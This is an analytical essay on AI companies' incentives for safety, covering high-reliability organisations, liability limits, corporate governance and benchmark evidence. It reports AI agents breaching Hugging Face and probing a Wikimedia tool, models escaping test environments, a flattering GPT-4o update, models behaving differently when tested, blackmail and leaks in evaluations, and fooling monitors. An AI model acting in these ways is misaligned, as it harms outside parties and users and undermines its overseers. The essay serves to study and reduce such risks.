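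The field is less uniform than it may look. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) found more opposition to the field's standard views than its interviewer had expected. This is only a partial answer, since people who disagree about a lot can still share a mistaken assumption. Defenders also value speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time at the frontier of AI.

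Interest in safety has also spread. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Wider interest should bring more scrutiny from outside the original circle of researchers, but it will also bring more people who join because the field is fashionable.

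### How to tell whether admiration is working

If this view is right, a company that weakens its safety promises should find it harder to hire and keep good researchers, even when it pays as much as its rivals. The effect should be strongest among people who no longer need the money. Some researchers should also accept lower pay to work where safety has a better reputation, as Stern's biologists did for the chance to publish.

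Anthropic's share sale is a test of this view. Researchers who joined mainly for the stock have less reason to stay once they can sell it, while those who joined because they admire the company's safety work should be slower to leave. The view would also gain support if researchers who do leave join companies with stricter safety practices, and lose support if they join whichever company seems most likely to build the most powerful model.

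As safety research gains standing, companies should also give safety teams more computing power and more say over releases. If they respond only with more papers, awards and impressive titles, safety work will be more admired but companies will still build AI the same way.

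## The view that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants and airlines

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its major launches. In October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he explained his resignation in an *Atlantic* essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its guardrails, and that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, citing the breach of Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also reports his proposal to run AI companies like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's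 mistake cannot cause a disaster.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes the staffer calling his colleagues smart and hard-working. But the staffer also wrote that they were too busy "sprinting" to consider big changes, and that he had never met anyone at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson also listed improvements, including better security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour during training. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra in the week of Robinson's essay because the model failed the company's own safety tests, which gives the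 reply some support. Still, many of the listed improvements look like responses to the previous summer's failures, which is roughly how Robinson says the company works.

### The case for releasing gradually

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". The company releases a system, watches how people use it and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge.

There is a good argument for releasing AI models in small steps. Millions of users will try things that a few hundred testers never think of, so some faults will appear only after release. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, those faults should be fairly small. A company that worked in private for five years and then released its best model would face all the problems at once, and schools, banks and governments would have had no time to prepare.

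The older industries learned from failure too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what past disasters can teach AI developers, repeats the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Airlines are safe today partly because investigators spent decades working out why aircraft crashed.

But learning from failure requires that people notice the failure, survive it and fix the cause before the next model arrives. Robinson thinks AI development is increasingly failing to meet these conditions. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he wants more safety research before companies develop more capable systems. Gradual public release also doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves before release, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did.

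A defender of gradual release could extend the idea to a company's own tests, giving a new model few permissions at first and adding more as it proves reliable. Robinson might well accept that. They would still disagree about how much a company has to know before each step, and whether it would wait if finding out took six months.

### What high-reliability organisations do

A high-reliability organisation runs a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began studying how some organisations manage this. They spent time on American aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant, and found that these organisations shared several habits.

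The best known is close attention to small failures. A seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the seaman. The lost tool was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, and most organisations would have done nothing more about it.

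AI companies now have plenty of near misses to study. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, believes that OpenAI's agents tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. A high-reliability organisation, such as an aircraft carrier, would take the failed attempt almost as seriously as a successful one, because the same agent might succeed against a weaker target. OpenAI is reviewing 50 petabytes of records for similar activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. That is a serious effort, but a high-reliability organisation would try to catch such events as they happened.

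These organisations also give authority to the person who sees the problem. Anyone on a carrier's deck can stop a landing, whatever their rank. At OpenAI, safety staff can recommend against a release but cannot forbid it. A similar rule at an AI company would let a junior engineer halt a test after seeing an agent contact an outside computer, and would protect the engineer if the alarm turned out to be false. Some alarms will be false, and if an organisation punishes people for them, staff will soon stop raising real ones.

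Independent checks come from people who don't answer to the manager with the deadline. Nuclear plants, for instance, invite experts from other plants to review them. The checkers also need their own evidence. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough to show it was safe. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that a safeguard tested on last year's model will work on a more capable one.

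Backups help most when they fail for different reasons. A reactor might have one cooling pump powered by the grid and another by a diesel engine, so that a power cut cannot stop both. Two AI monitors built from the same model are like two pumps on one cable, since an agent that fools the first will probably fool the second. A limit on which computers the agent can reach would be a better backup, because it works even if the agent's reasoning looks innocent to a monitor.

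Finally, pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and nuclear operators rehearse losing their cooling water. An AI company could rehearse a model's escape from its test environment to work out who cuts off its access, how quickly, who warns the other companies involved, and what happens if the person in charge is asleep. This would probably reveal some embarrassing problems, such as an emergency contact who has left the company.

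All of this takes time and staff. The organisations that the Berkeley group studied could spare both because no rival would take their business if they stopped work for a safety check. A navy has no customers to lose, governments run air traffic control, and the nuclear plant belonged to a utility with a regulated monopoly.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because of two features of their design. The first is "interactive complexity", which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The second is "tight coupling", which means that one event follows another so quickly that people have little time to step in.

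A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people can usually fix a problem in one department before it spreads. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The accident began when pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Operators wrongly concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but together they misled trained people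 who were trying to protect the plant.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. Adding backups can make matters worse, since each one adds parts that can interact in new ways. He also thought that complexity calls for letting people on the spot improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses, and that an organisation could not do both well. He recommended giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

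The Berkeley researchers' answer to the dilemma was that aircraft carrier crews follow the chain of command in routine work, but let whoever knows most about the problem make the decisions when things speed up. An organisation can apparently work both ways, at least with constant training.

Kroll and colleagues also reply that before most disasters, somebody knew about the danger and the organisation failed to act. They call it a misconception that most disasters are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals in its booster rockets could fail in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept warning signs because nothing terrible has happened yet. If most disasters are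 like *Challenger*, better habits could prevent many of them.

This does not refute Perrow's theory, because an accident can also happen when every part works as intended. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that American health-care providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used each patient's past costs as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had worried about bias.

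A record without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. There had been no accidental nuclear war when the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the history of American nuclear weapons for *The Limits of Safety* (1993), but he found many more close calls than the public record suggested.

AI agents seem to fit Perrow's description. Training produces behaviour that nobody designed, and an agent can act on many computers before a person has read the first alert. However, tight coupling is partly a choice. A company can make an agent wait for approval before it accesses anyone else's systems, or limit how many actions it takes per minute. These measures make the agent slower and less useful, which is another form of the alignment tax. Perrow's theory is a strong reason to accept this loss, but a weaker reason to think that every safeguard is futile.

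### Three checks and a deadline

A simple calculation shows why the habits of the whole organisation matter as well as the quality of each check. Suppose that an AI company runs three checks before giving a new agent access to the internet: an automated test, a review by its safety team and an outside evaluation. Each misses one dangerous fault in ten. If the checks are independent, the chance that all three miss the same fault is one in a thousand:

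0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that deadline pressure disables all three checks 5% of the time. The automated test runs on an old version of the agent, the safety team skims the results, and the outsiders get two days instead of three weeks. The chance of missing a fault becomes:

(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051

The company now misses about 5.1% of dangerous faults, roughly fifty times as many as it expected. Adding a fourth check that suffered from the same pressure would reduce this only to 5.0%, while halving the number of rushed launches would reduce it to 2.6%.

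The 5% is invented, and the true figure could be much lower or higher, but the example shows why Kroll and colleagues distrust risk estimates that multiply small probabilities together. They make a similar criticism of the "Swiss cheese model", in which safeguards are like slices of cheese with holes in different places, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. They object that the model treats failures as random. A deadline can weaken every safeguard at once. They find "permanent and relentless rush work", one of their preconditions for disaster, throughout the technology industry, and Robinson describes something close to it at OpenAI.

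### The case for a culture of safety in AI

In 2023, David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk and policy, argued that AI needs a safety culture because most other safety measures depend on it. If people at a company don't care about safety, its tests and audits become formalities, and the company will try to avoid regulation or make it useless. Carmakers have cheated on emissions tests, for example, and fraudulent companies have passed audits. Audits and standards help people who do care about safety find problems they want to fix.

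Manheim also thought that shared norms could change a whole industry, because they make careless companies easier to notice. This view overlaps with the hope that researchers will come to admire safety work, but it also depends on how other employees behave. A company could have many admired safety researchers and still have engineers who switch off a monitor because it slows down their tests.

Manheim acknowledged several obstacles to building a safety culture in AI. Unlike pilots and reactor operators, AI developers mostly don't share the risks they create, which makes those risks easier to ignore. Older industries also reinforce their safety cultures with routines such as checklists and drills, but he doubted that routines built for present dangers would work for most AI risks. AI developers took many of their habits from universities, where few researchers worry about harm from their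 work, and from startups that prize speed. Cultures are hard to change once they form, and companies were not hiring people who cared about safety culture.

Manheim suggested that companies try to anticipate risks, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and undergo outside audits. By his argument, audits work best at companies that already care about safety, so they seem likely to help least at the companies that need them most. He thought an audit could still help there by making a company's lack of safety common knowledge.

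Kroll and colleagues give a related warning that safety takes continual effort and repair. They criticise the assumption that a company can solve it once by adding a better model, a new filter or more documentation. A company could hire a dozen nuclear engineers, as Robinson's criticism might suggest, and learn little from them if they had no power to delay a launch. Kroll and colleagues favour senior safety posts, rewards for habitual critics (they call them "curmudgeons"), honest reviews after near misses and clear records of who is responsible for what. Even these could become rituals, since a review after a near miss is useful only if somebody is willing to hear that the launch schedule caused it.

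### Where the comparison breaks down

AI researchers lack the broad agreement that nuclear engineers have about what they are trying to prevent. Nuclear engineers know that a reactor core melts without cooling, and they can trace the ways in which cooling might fail. In AI, even people who recommend the same older industries as a model disagree about the danger. Robinson fears minds that "could be smarter than we are" and might not do what people want. Kroll and colleagues dismiss catastrophe from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from the risks of systems in use. A company that followed both would struggle to decide what its safety drills should prepare for.

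Safety is also harder to measure in AI systems. An inspector can measure the pressure in a pipe, but Robinson calls the AI industry's measures of how well its systems match human values "coarse". A capable model may also be able to tell when it is being tested and behave differently.

AI systems also change much faster. A reactor runs for decades on largely the same design, so its operators can learn its quirks and pass that knowledge on. Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years averaged about one every three and a half months. A checklist that fits one model may miss the most dangerous ability of the next, and a team that has just learned how one model fails may soon be working with another.

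There are also too few past disasters to learn from, which is fortunate but makes the risk hard to estimate. Suppose that a company has launched 12 models without a catastrophe, and that each launch carried the same chance of one, *p*. The chance of getting through all 12 safely is (1 − *p*)¹². Even if *p* were 22%, the company would have had about a 5% chance of such a record:

(1 − 0.22)¹² ≈ 0.05

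So an AI company with 12 safe launches can rule out only a risk above about 22% per launch, at 95% confidence. Airlines can detect far smaller risks because they make tens of millions of flights a year. The calculation is also too favorable to the AI company, because it assumes that the next model will be no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

These differences weaken some parts of the comparison more than others. A developer cannot honestly calculate the yearly chance of a disaster, as a reactor designer tries to, but it can let a junior engineer stop a test or rehearse cutting off a model's access without an agreed list of failures. Those practices are most useful when people don't know what will go wrong. Any AI company could adopt them now, but Robinson doubted that companies would adopt enough of them unprompted. Bot Mutiny reports his conclusion that "stronger incentives for safety"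 have to come from outside the company.

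## The view that only outside rules and liability change behaviour

Some people go further than Robinson and doubt that anything inside an AI company will make it give up much money for safety. They regard Anthropic and OpenAI as ordinary profit-maximising firms, despite their mission statements, and expect them to spend on safety only while doing so is profitable. On this view, governments that want more would have to change what is profitable, by requiring safeguards or making companies pay for the harm they cause.

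This view could be true even if AI companies have good leaders. The Financial Times column *AI companies are just companies* accepts that Dario Amodei sincerely wants to steer AI away from harm, but calls his words "just noise" because they don't change his company's incentives.

### The price of staying at the frontier

A developer that wants to influence its rivals or study the most capable models has to keep building such models itself. This takes more money than charities can provide. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Backers who provide capital on this scale expect a return. If a developer kept withholding finished models out of caution they thought excessive, they could fund a rival instead, and the cautious developer would fall behind. If this happened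 repeatedly, the companies left at the frontier would be the ones that put profit first, even if every founder had started with good intentions.

The Financial Times columnist notes that OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single funding round, and also expects investors to sack any chief executive whose balance of safety and competition displeases them.

Sceptics often cite the dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by its non-profit board in November 2023. Microsoft, which supplied most of the company's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and within days he was back in charge. The board had full legal authority but lost to the people who controlled the computers and could hire away the researchers. The example is imperfect because the board accused Altman of lacking candour and did not say the dispute was about safety.

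If the sceptics are right, a safety framework lasts only until following it becomes expensive, since the leaders who wrote it can rewrite it. Outsiders should also treat a developer's policy staff as lobbyists, however much those staff care about safety. But the argument doesn't imply that technical safety work at these companies is worthless, and the sceptics still expect developers to pay for the kinds that help sales.

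One objection is that real companies don't maximize profit. A firm with few rivals can put some principles ahead of profit, and OpenAI raised billions of dollars while it still capped investors' returns, though it later gave up the cap. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, calls such firms "mission-constrained" at most, and adds that fewer than 100 people have the skill to lead the necessary research. Many of them care about things other than money, so a company that ignored their views could lose them.

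The claim that every frontier company must maximise profit is therefore too strong. It is harder to say how much profit a developer would give up. Some sceptics ask when a developer last did something for safety that cost it a lot and didn't also improve its product or its image. One sceptic could think only of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's delays to Astra might count too, although they came after an embarrassing breach.

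Anthropic's share filing gives the sceptics some support. Mowshowitz reads it as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research by using its models to build their successors. A company that believes this has a strong reason to keep going even when its safety staff would like more time.

### A company can lose only what it owns

Even if the sceptics are wrong about motives, and courts always make AI companies pay for as much of the damage they cause as they can afford, the companies would still have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. A firm cannot pay damages beyond what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it. This is known as the judgment-proof problem.

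*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an illustration of the problem from Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Ball imagined a cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. He put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so the company would be insolvent long before it had paid the full bill. Ball therefore saw "little incentive" for it to incur real costs today to avoid such harms.

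For example, suppose the attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costing $20 billion a year would halve that chance.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose | $5 trillion | $800 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at 1% risk | $50 billion | $8 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at 0.5% risk | $25 billion | $4 billion |
| Yearly saving from the safeguard | $25 billion | $4 billion |
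| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $20 billion | $20 billion |

The safeguard is worth $5 billion a year more than it costs, but a company that bought it would be $16 billion a year worse off. The company would have to be worth $4 trillion before the purchase made financial sense:

0.5% × $4 trillion = $20 billion

The 1% risk is only an illustration. A smaller risk would reduce society's and the company's expected losses by the same proportion, so the company would still face only 16% of the expected harm.

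Baker thinks "little incentive" is too pessimistic, because the threat of losing the whole company still justifies a good deal of spending. He also thinks the first dollars spent on safety probably do the most good. In his example, the risk is one in 10,000 and the company can lose only $400 billion, since much of its market value would vanish in a crisis. The company then bears 8% of the expected harm. With diminishing returns, it would choose to spend $13.3 million on prevention, while society would want $35.2 million. Although the company spends more than a third of what society would want, it leaves more than ten times as much risk as society would accept.

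Changing the legal standard only partly helps. Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, argues that they can't do this when only the company has the evidence. It has drafted a strict liability bill, under which a developer would pay even if it had been careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, makes a similar argument using the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, so an outsider would have struggled to prove what it had done wrong.

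Strict liability would make it easier for Hugging Face to recover its losses, and would give OpenAI more reason to prevent breaches of that size. But a company that caused a $5 trillion disaster could still lose only what it owns.

Other proposals try to raise that limit. An essay in Lawfare suggests making all the frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for, which would also give them a reason to watch one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that the companies would own together.

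A government could also require the $20 billion safeguard. That avoids the limit, because the company has to act before the harm rather than pay afterwards. But officials would need to know which safeguard halves the risk, and at present even the developers often don't know.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Ball is worried about weak incentives, but giving up some lawsuits in exchange for good checks might be sensible if lawsuits do little to deter a catastrophe. Victims of smaller harms would be worse off, because lawsuits can deter companies from causing those harms quite well.

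### Founders live in the same world

The calculation counts only the money a company could lose. Even without legal liability, Anthropic's founders and staff have a reason to prevent a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company, because it might also kill them or their families.

This seems right, and it probably explains some of the safety work that customers don't pay for. It applies best to disasters that would affect everyone. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals in another country could do enormous damage without harming a founder in San Francisco, except financially.

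Even in a global disaster, the founders would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Someone who accepts a 1% risk of death in return for wealth, fame and a chance to cure diseases may be making a reasonable choice for themselves, but they are also imposing that risk on billions of people who get much less in return and had no say. And if a founder thinks a rival will build the same model anyway, stopping will seem to do little to reduce the danger.

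### Two equilibria

Some safety advocates have another reason to doubt that good intentions are enough. They think two equilibria, or balances that tend to restore themselves, determine how much safety work companies do.

The first concerns money. Suppose an AI company finds it worthwhile to spend $100 million a year on monitoring its agents. A charity then pays for $30 million of the same research and publishes it. The company can use the results and cut its own spending to $70 million, so the total remains $100 million. A donor would do better to fund work the company would never have funded, such as more ambitious alignment research, or to campaign for laws that make the company want to spend more.

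The second concerns fear. When AI systems fail visibly, companies, voters and governments worry more and demand more safety. If the extra work reduces failures, the worry fades. Safety effort can then fall behind as models improve, until an incident like the Hugging Face breach revives the worry. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks that summer. A member of Congress then gave the keynote at an event on how policymakers should respond.

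On this view, work that prevents small, visible failures might do little good in the long run, because it also removes the warnings that would have led to stronger laws. It could even do slight harm if it delayed those laws until AI systems were capable of taking over, when people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure.

This argument calls for caution because nobody can choose how severe a warning incident will be, and the people it hurts haven't agreed to be an example. Governments may respond badly or not at all. People may also miss the warning. OpenAI apparently learned of its own role in the breach only after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Advocates of the model also want safety-minded people to stay at AI companies, because they worry that less committed staff would hide problems in ways that taught models to deceive.

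The breach is also evidence against the strictest version of the view that only law matters. OpenAI tightened its test environments and slowed work on Astra within weeks, before any new law required it. Fear of future laws may have played a part, but embarrassment and the prospect of losing customers presumably did too.

### Company structures that protect the mission

AI companies reply that they have already dealt with pressure from investors by changing who controls the company. Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement.

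The first layer is Anthropic's legal form as a public benefit corporation, which lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. The company must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects, but under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty. One of Nottingham's readers adds that a company with huge computing bills has a strong incentive to keep its investors happy, whatever its legal form.

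The second layer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to weigh the public interest properly when a decision would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The trust could at first choose one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and can now choose a majority.

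A trust with the right to appoint most of a board may not hold a majority in practice. In early October 2026, Anthropic's trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats but had left one of the four empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the LessWrong user loops (2026). Its directors therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

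The trust also has no say over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. If trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against releasing it or replace directors, but the model might be released before they had replaced them. The four current trustees include a former central banker and the head of a global health charity, but nobody known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz considers the trust a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

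It is also unclear who can overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism, said that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it on terms Anthropic had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could end it. loops found no such power in the company's charter and presumes it is in the trust agreement, which is still private. According to Mowshowitz, the structure for the share sale lets the founders overrule the trust if employees join them.

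The third layer, added with the share sale, restrains investors much more firmly. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters, however many shares they buy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The special share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

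So the Financial Times columnist's prediction seems wrong for Anthropic, at least for now. If Amodei delayed a model and the share price halved, shareholders could sell but couldn't sack him. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which may make the share price matter less to them.

But the share that protects the founders from investors doesn't protect the public, because it would also make the founders harder to stop if they came to believe that winning the race was the safest course. Anthropic would also still need outside money. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. Most of the difference has to come from customers or new investors, and both could go elsewhere if Anthropic fell far behind.

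OpenAI's protections depend more on public officials, because it made its promises about safety decisions to two attorneys general. Officials can enforce a promise against a company's wishes, which a founder's share can't do, but they can also agree to relax it. If OpenAI's structure got in the way of a share sale, a critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see the company ask them to do that.

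### Rules that favour the largest companies

If AI companies follow their financial interests, their requests for regulation also deserve suspicion. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that governments should ask whether such rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, agrees and accuses the largest developers of trying to keep newer competitors out. Harrison invests in startups, which would gain from lighter rules.

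The worry has a sound economic basis. Suppose a new law requires tests and paperwork costing $10 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day, so it would take in enough to cover the yearly cost in under two hours. A startup with yearly revenue of $20 million would have to spend half of it on complying. With fewer new rivals, the large companies could charge more and might feel less pressure to improve.

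However, large developers don't always behave as this theory predicts. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that targeted the most expensive models and would have spared most startups. A company may support rules that burden its rivals but oppose rules that burden it, so its support for "regulation" in general is a poor guide to its position on a particular bill.

Liability can also help small companies. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller firms that build products with their models, though those firms have little ability to test or fix the models. A law that kept responsibility with the developer would remove this burden from the startups that Harrison wants to protect.

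The judgment-proof problem is worse for small developers, though. In the earlier example, a company worth $1 billion would face an expected loss of only $10 million a year from a risk that costs society $50 billion. If the company were exempt from the rules, it would have almost no financial reason to prevent the disaster, but requiring it to carry enough insurance could put it out of business. A government could reduce this conflict by basing its rules on what a model can do rather than on company size, which would exempt most startups. But a small company with a very dangerous model would still have to pay for safeguards it might not be able to afford.

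## Do buyers and investors reward the safety that matters most?

People who expect customers to pay for safety and sceptics who trust only the law agree that developers will do safety work that helps sales. They disagree about how much of the important safety work helps sales.

### Training from human feedback

The optimists' best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rates a model's answers in training by combining several "reward signals", which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

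Training on feedback made models easier to control and much easier to sell. A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions, while one trained on feedback usually does what the user asked and can also learn to refuse requests. By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Rivals adopted similar training without any law requiring it.

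Even here, the commercial product was not safer in every way. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with base models, which have not had this kind of training. The chat models' confidence matched their accuracy less closely, with an average error 11.5% higher. Someone who asks about a drug dose needs to know how likely the answer is to be right, but may still prefer one that sounds confident.

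### The flattering update

User approval led OpenAI to release a less safe version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, starting on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was one of several changes that had each looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

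Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' vague doubts against clear approval from users, and it chose to release the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it later described the release as "the wrong call".

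OpenAI reversed the update within days, but this flattery was blatant. A milder version might have kept its good ratings for months while doing some of the same harm. OpenAI also promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when tests on users looked good, which gives the commercial signal less weight.

Selling to businesses should reduce this temptation. A company that uses a model to check its accounts loses money if the model agrees with every mistake. But flattery is a fairly easy case, because the person being flattered is also the customer.

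### Does safety come free with capability?

Some safety scores improve whenever a developer builds a more capable model, which it wants to do anyway. Ren and colleagues tried to find out which scores these are. One of those colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, had earlier proposed crediting only safety gains beyond those that come from general ability.

Ren and colleagues first combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They could do this because models that do well on one such test usually do well on the others. The score was the weighted combination of results that varied most across the models, and it captured about 71% of the variation. The researchers then checked whether each safety test put the models in the same order as the capability score. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and −100%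 means the reverse order. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
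| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one of these tests, a version of a bias test, as a safety result. The test's designers had included that version only to check whether models could answer the questions.

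The last rows of the table matter more for incentives. More capable models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge about weapons, so ordinary commercial progress made these problems worse, and somebody had to fund work to reduce them. The weapons result is almost true by definition, since a model with more knowledge of biology also has more knowledge of dangerous biology. The sycophancy result is more surprising, and OpenAI had a problem with sycophancy the following year.

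The study measured capability rather than profit, its models are much weaker than today's, and a low correlation doesn't make a test a good one. But later work also suggests that safe behaviour doesn't automatically come with a better product. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were to act dangerously when working as agents, and compared this with their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The correlation between popularity and safety was only about 0.10.

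*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper conflict. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and the sample is small.

Their results are also relevant to the hope that safeguards customers buy will protect everyone else. One of their tests, InjecAgent, measures whether an agent resists instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads, which mainly protects the customer. Another, AgentHarm, measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks its user requests, which mainly protects other people. If the hope were right, models that did well on one test should tend to do well on the other.

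GPT-4.1-nano had the best score for resisting hidden instructions (0.94 out of 1) but scored only 0.42 for avoiding harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score for avoiding harmful tasks (0.89) but one of the worst for resisting hidden instructions (0.32). AgentHarm, the harmful-task benchmark, measures how much of a task a model completes, so a weak model may look safe because it can't do the task. Still, a bank that chose the model least likely to be hijacked could not rely on it to refuse to help criminals.

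Buyers would also struggle to compare models on safety in general. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 tests and found that those sharing a safety label often rank models differently, while those sharing a capability label rank them similarly. This may be because words like "safety" cover several different things. On the main score of another test that Wang and colleagues studied, a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models, so a buyer who trusted that score could pay extra for a worse product.

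### Who pays when a chatbot makes a mistake

Even for ordinary accidents, the company that can prevent them most cheaply may not be the one that pays for them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how this affects incentives.

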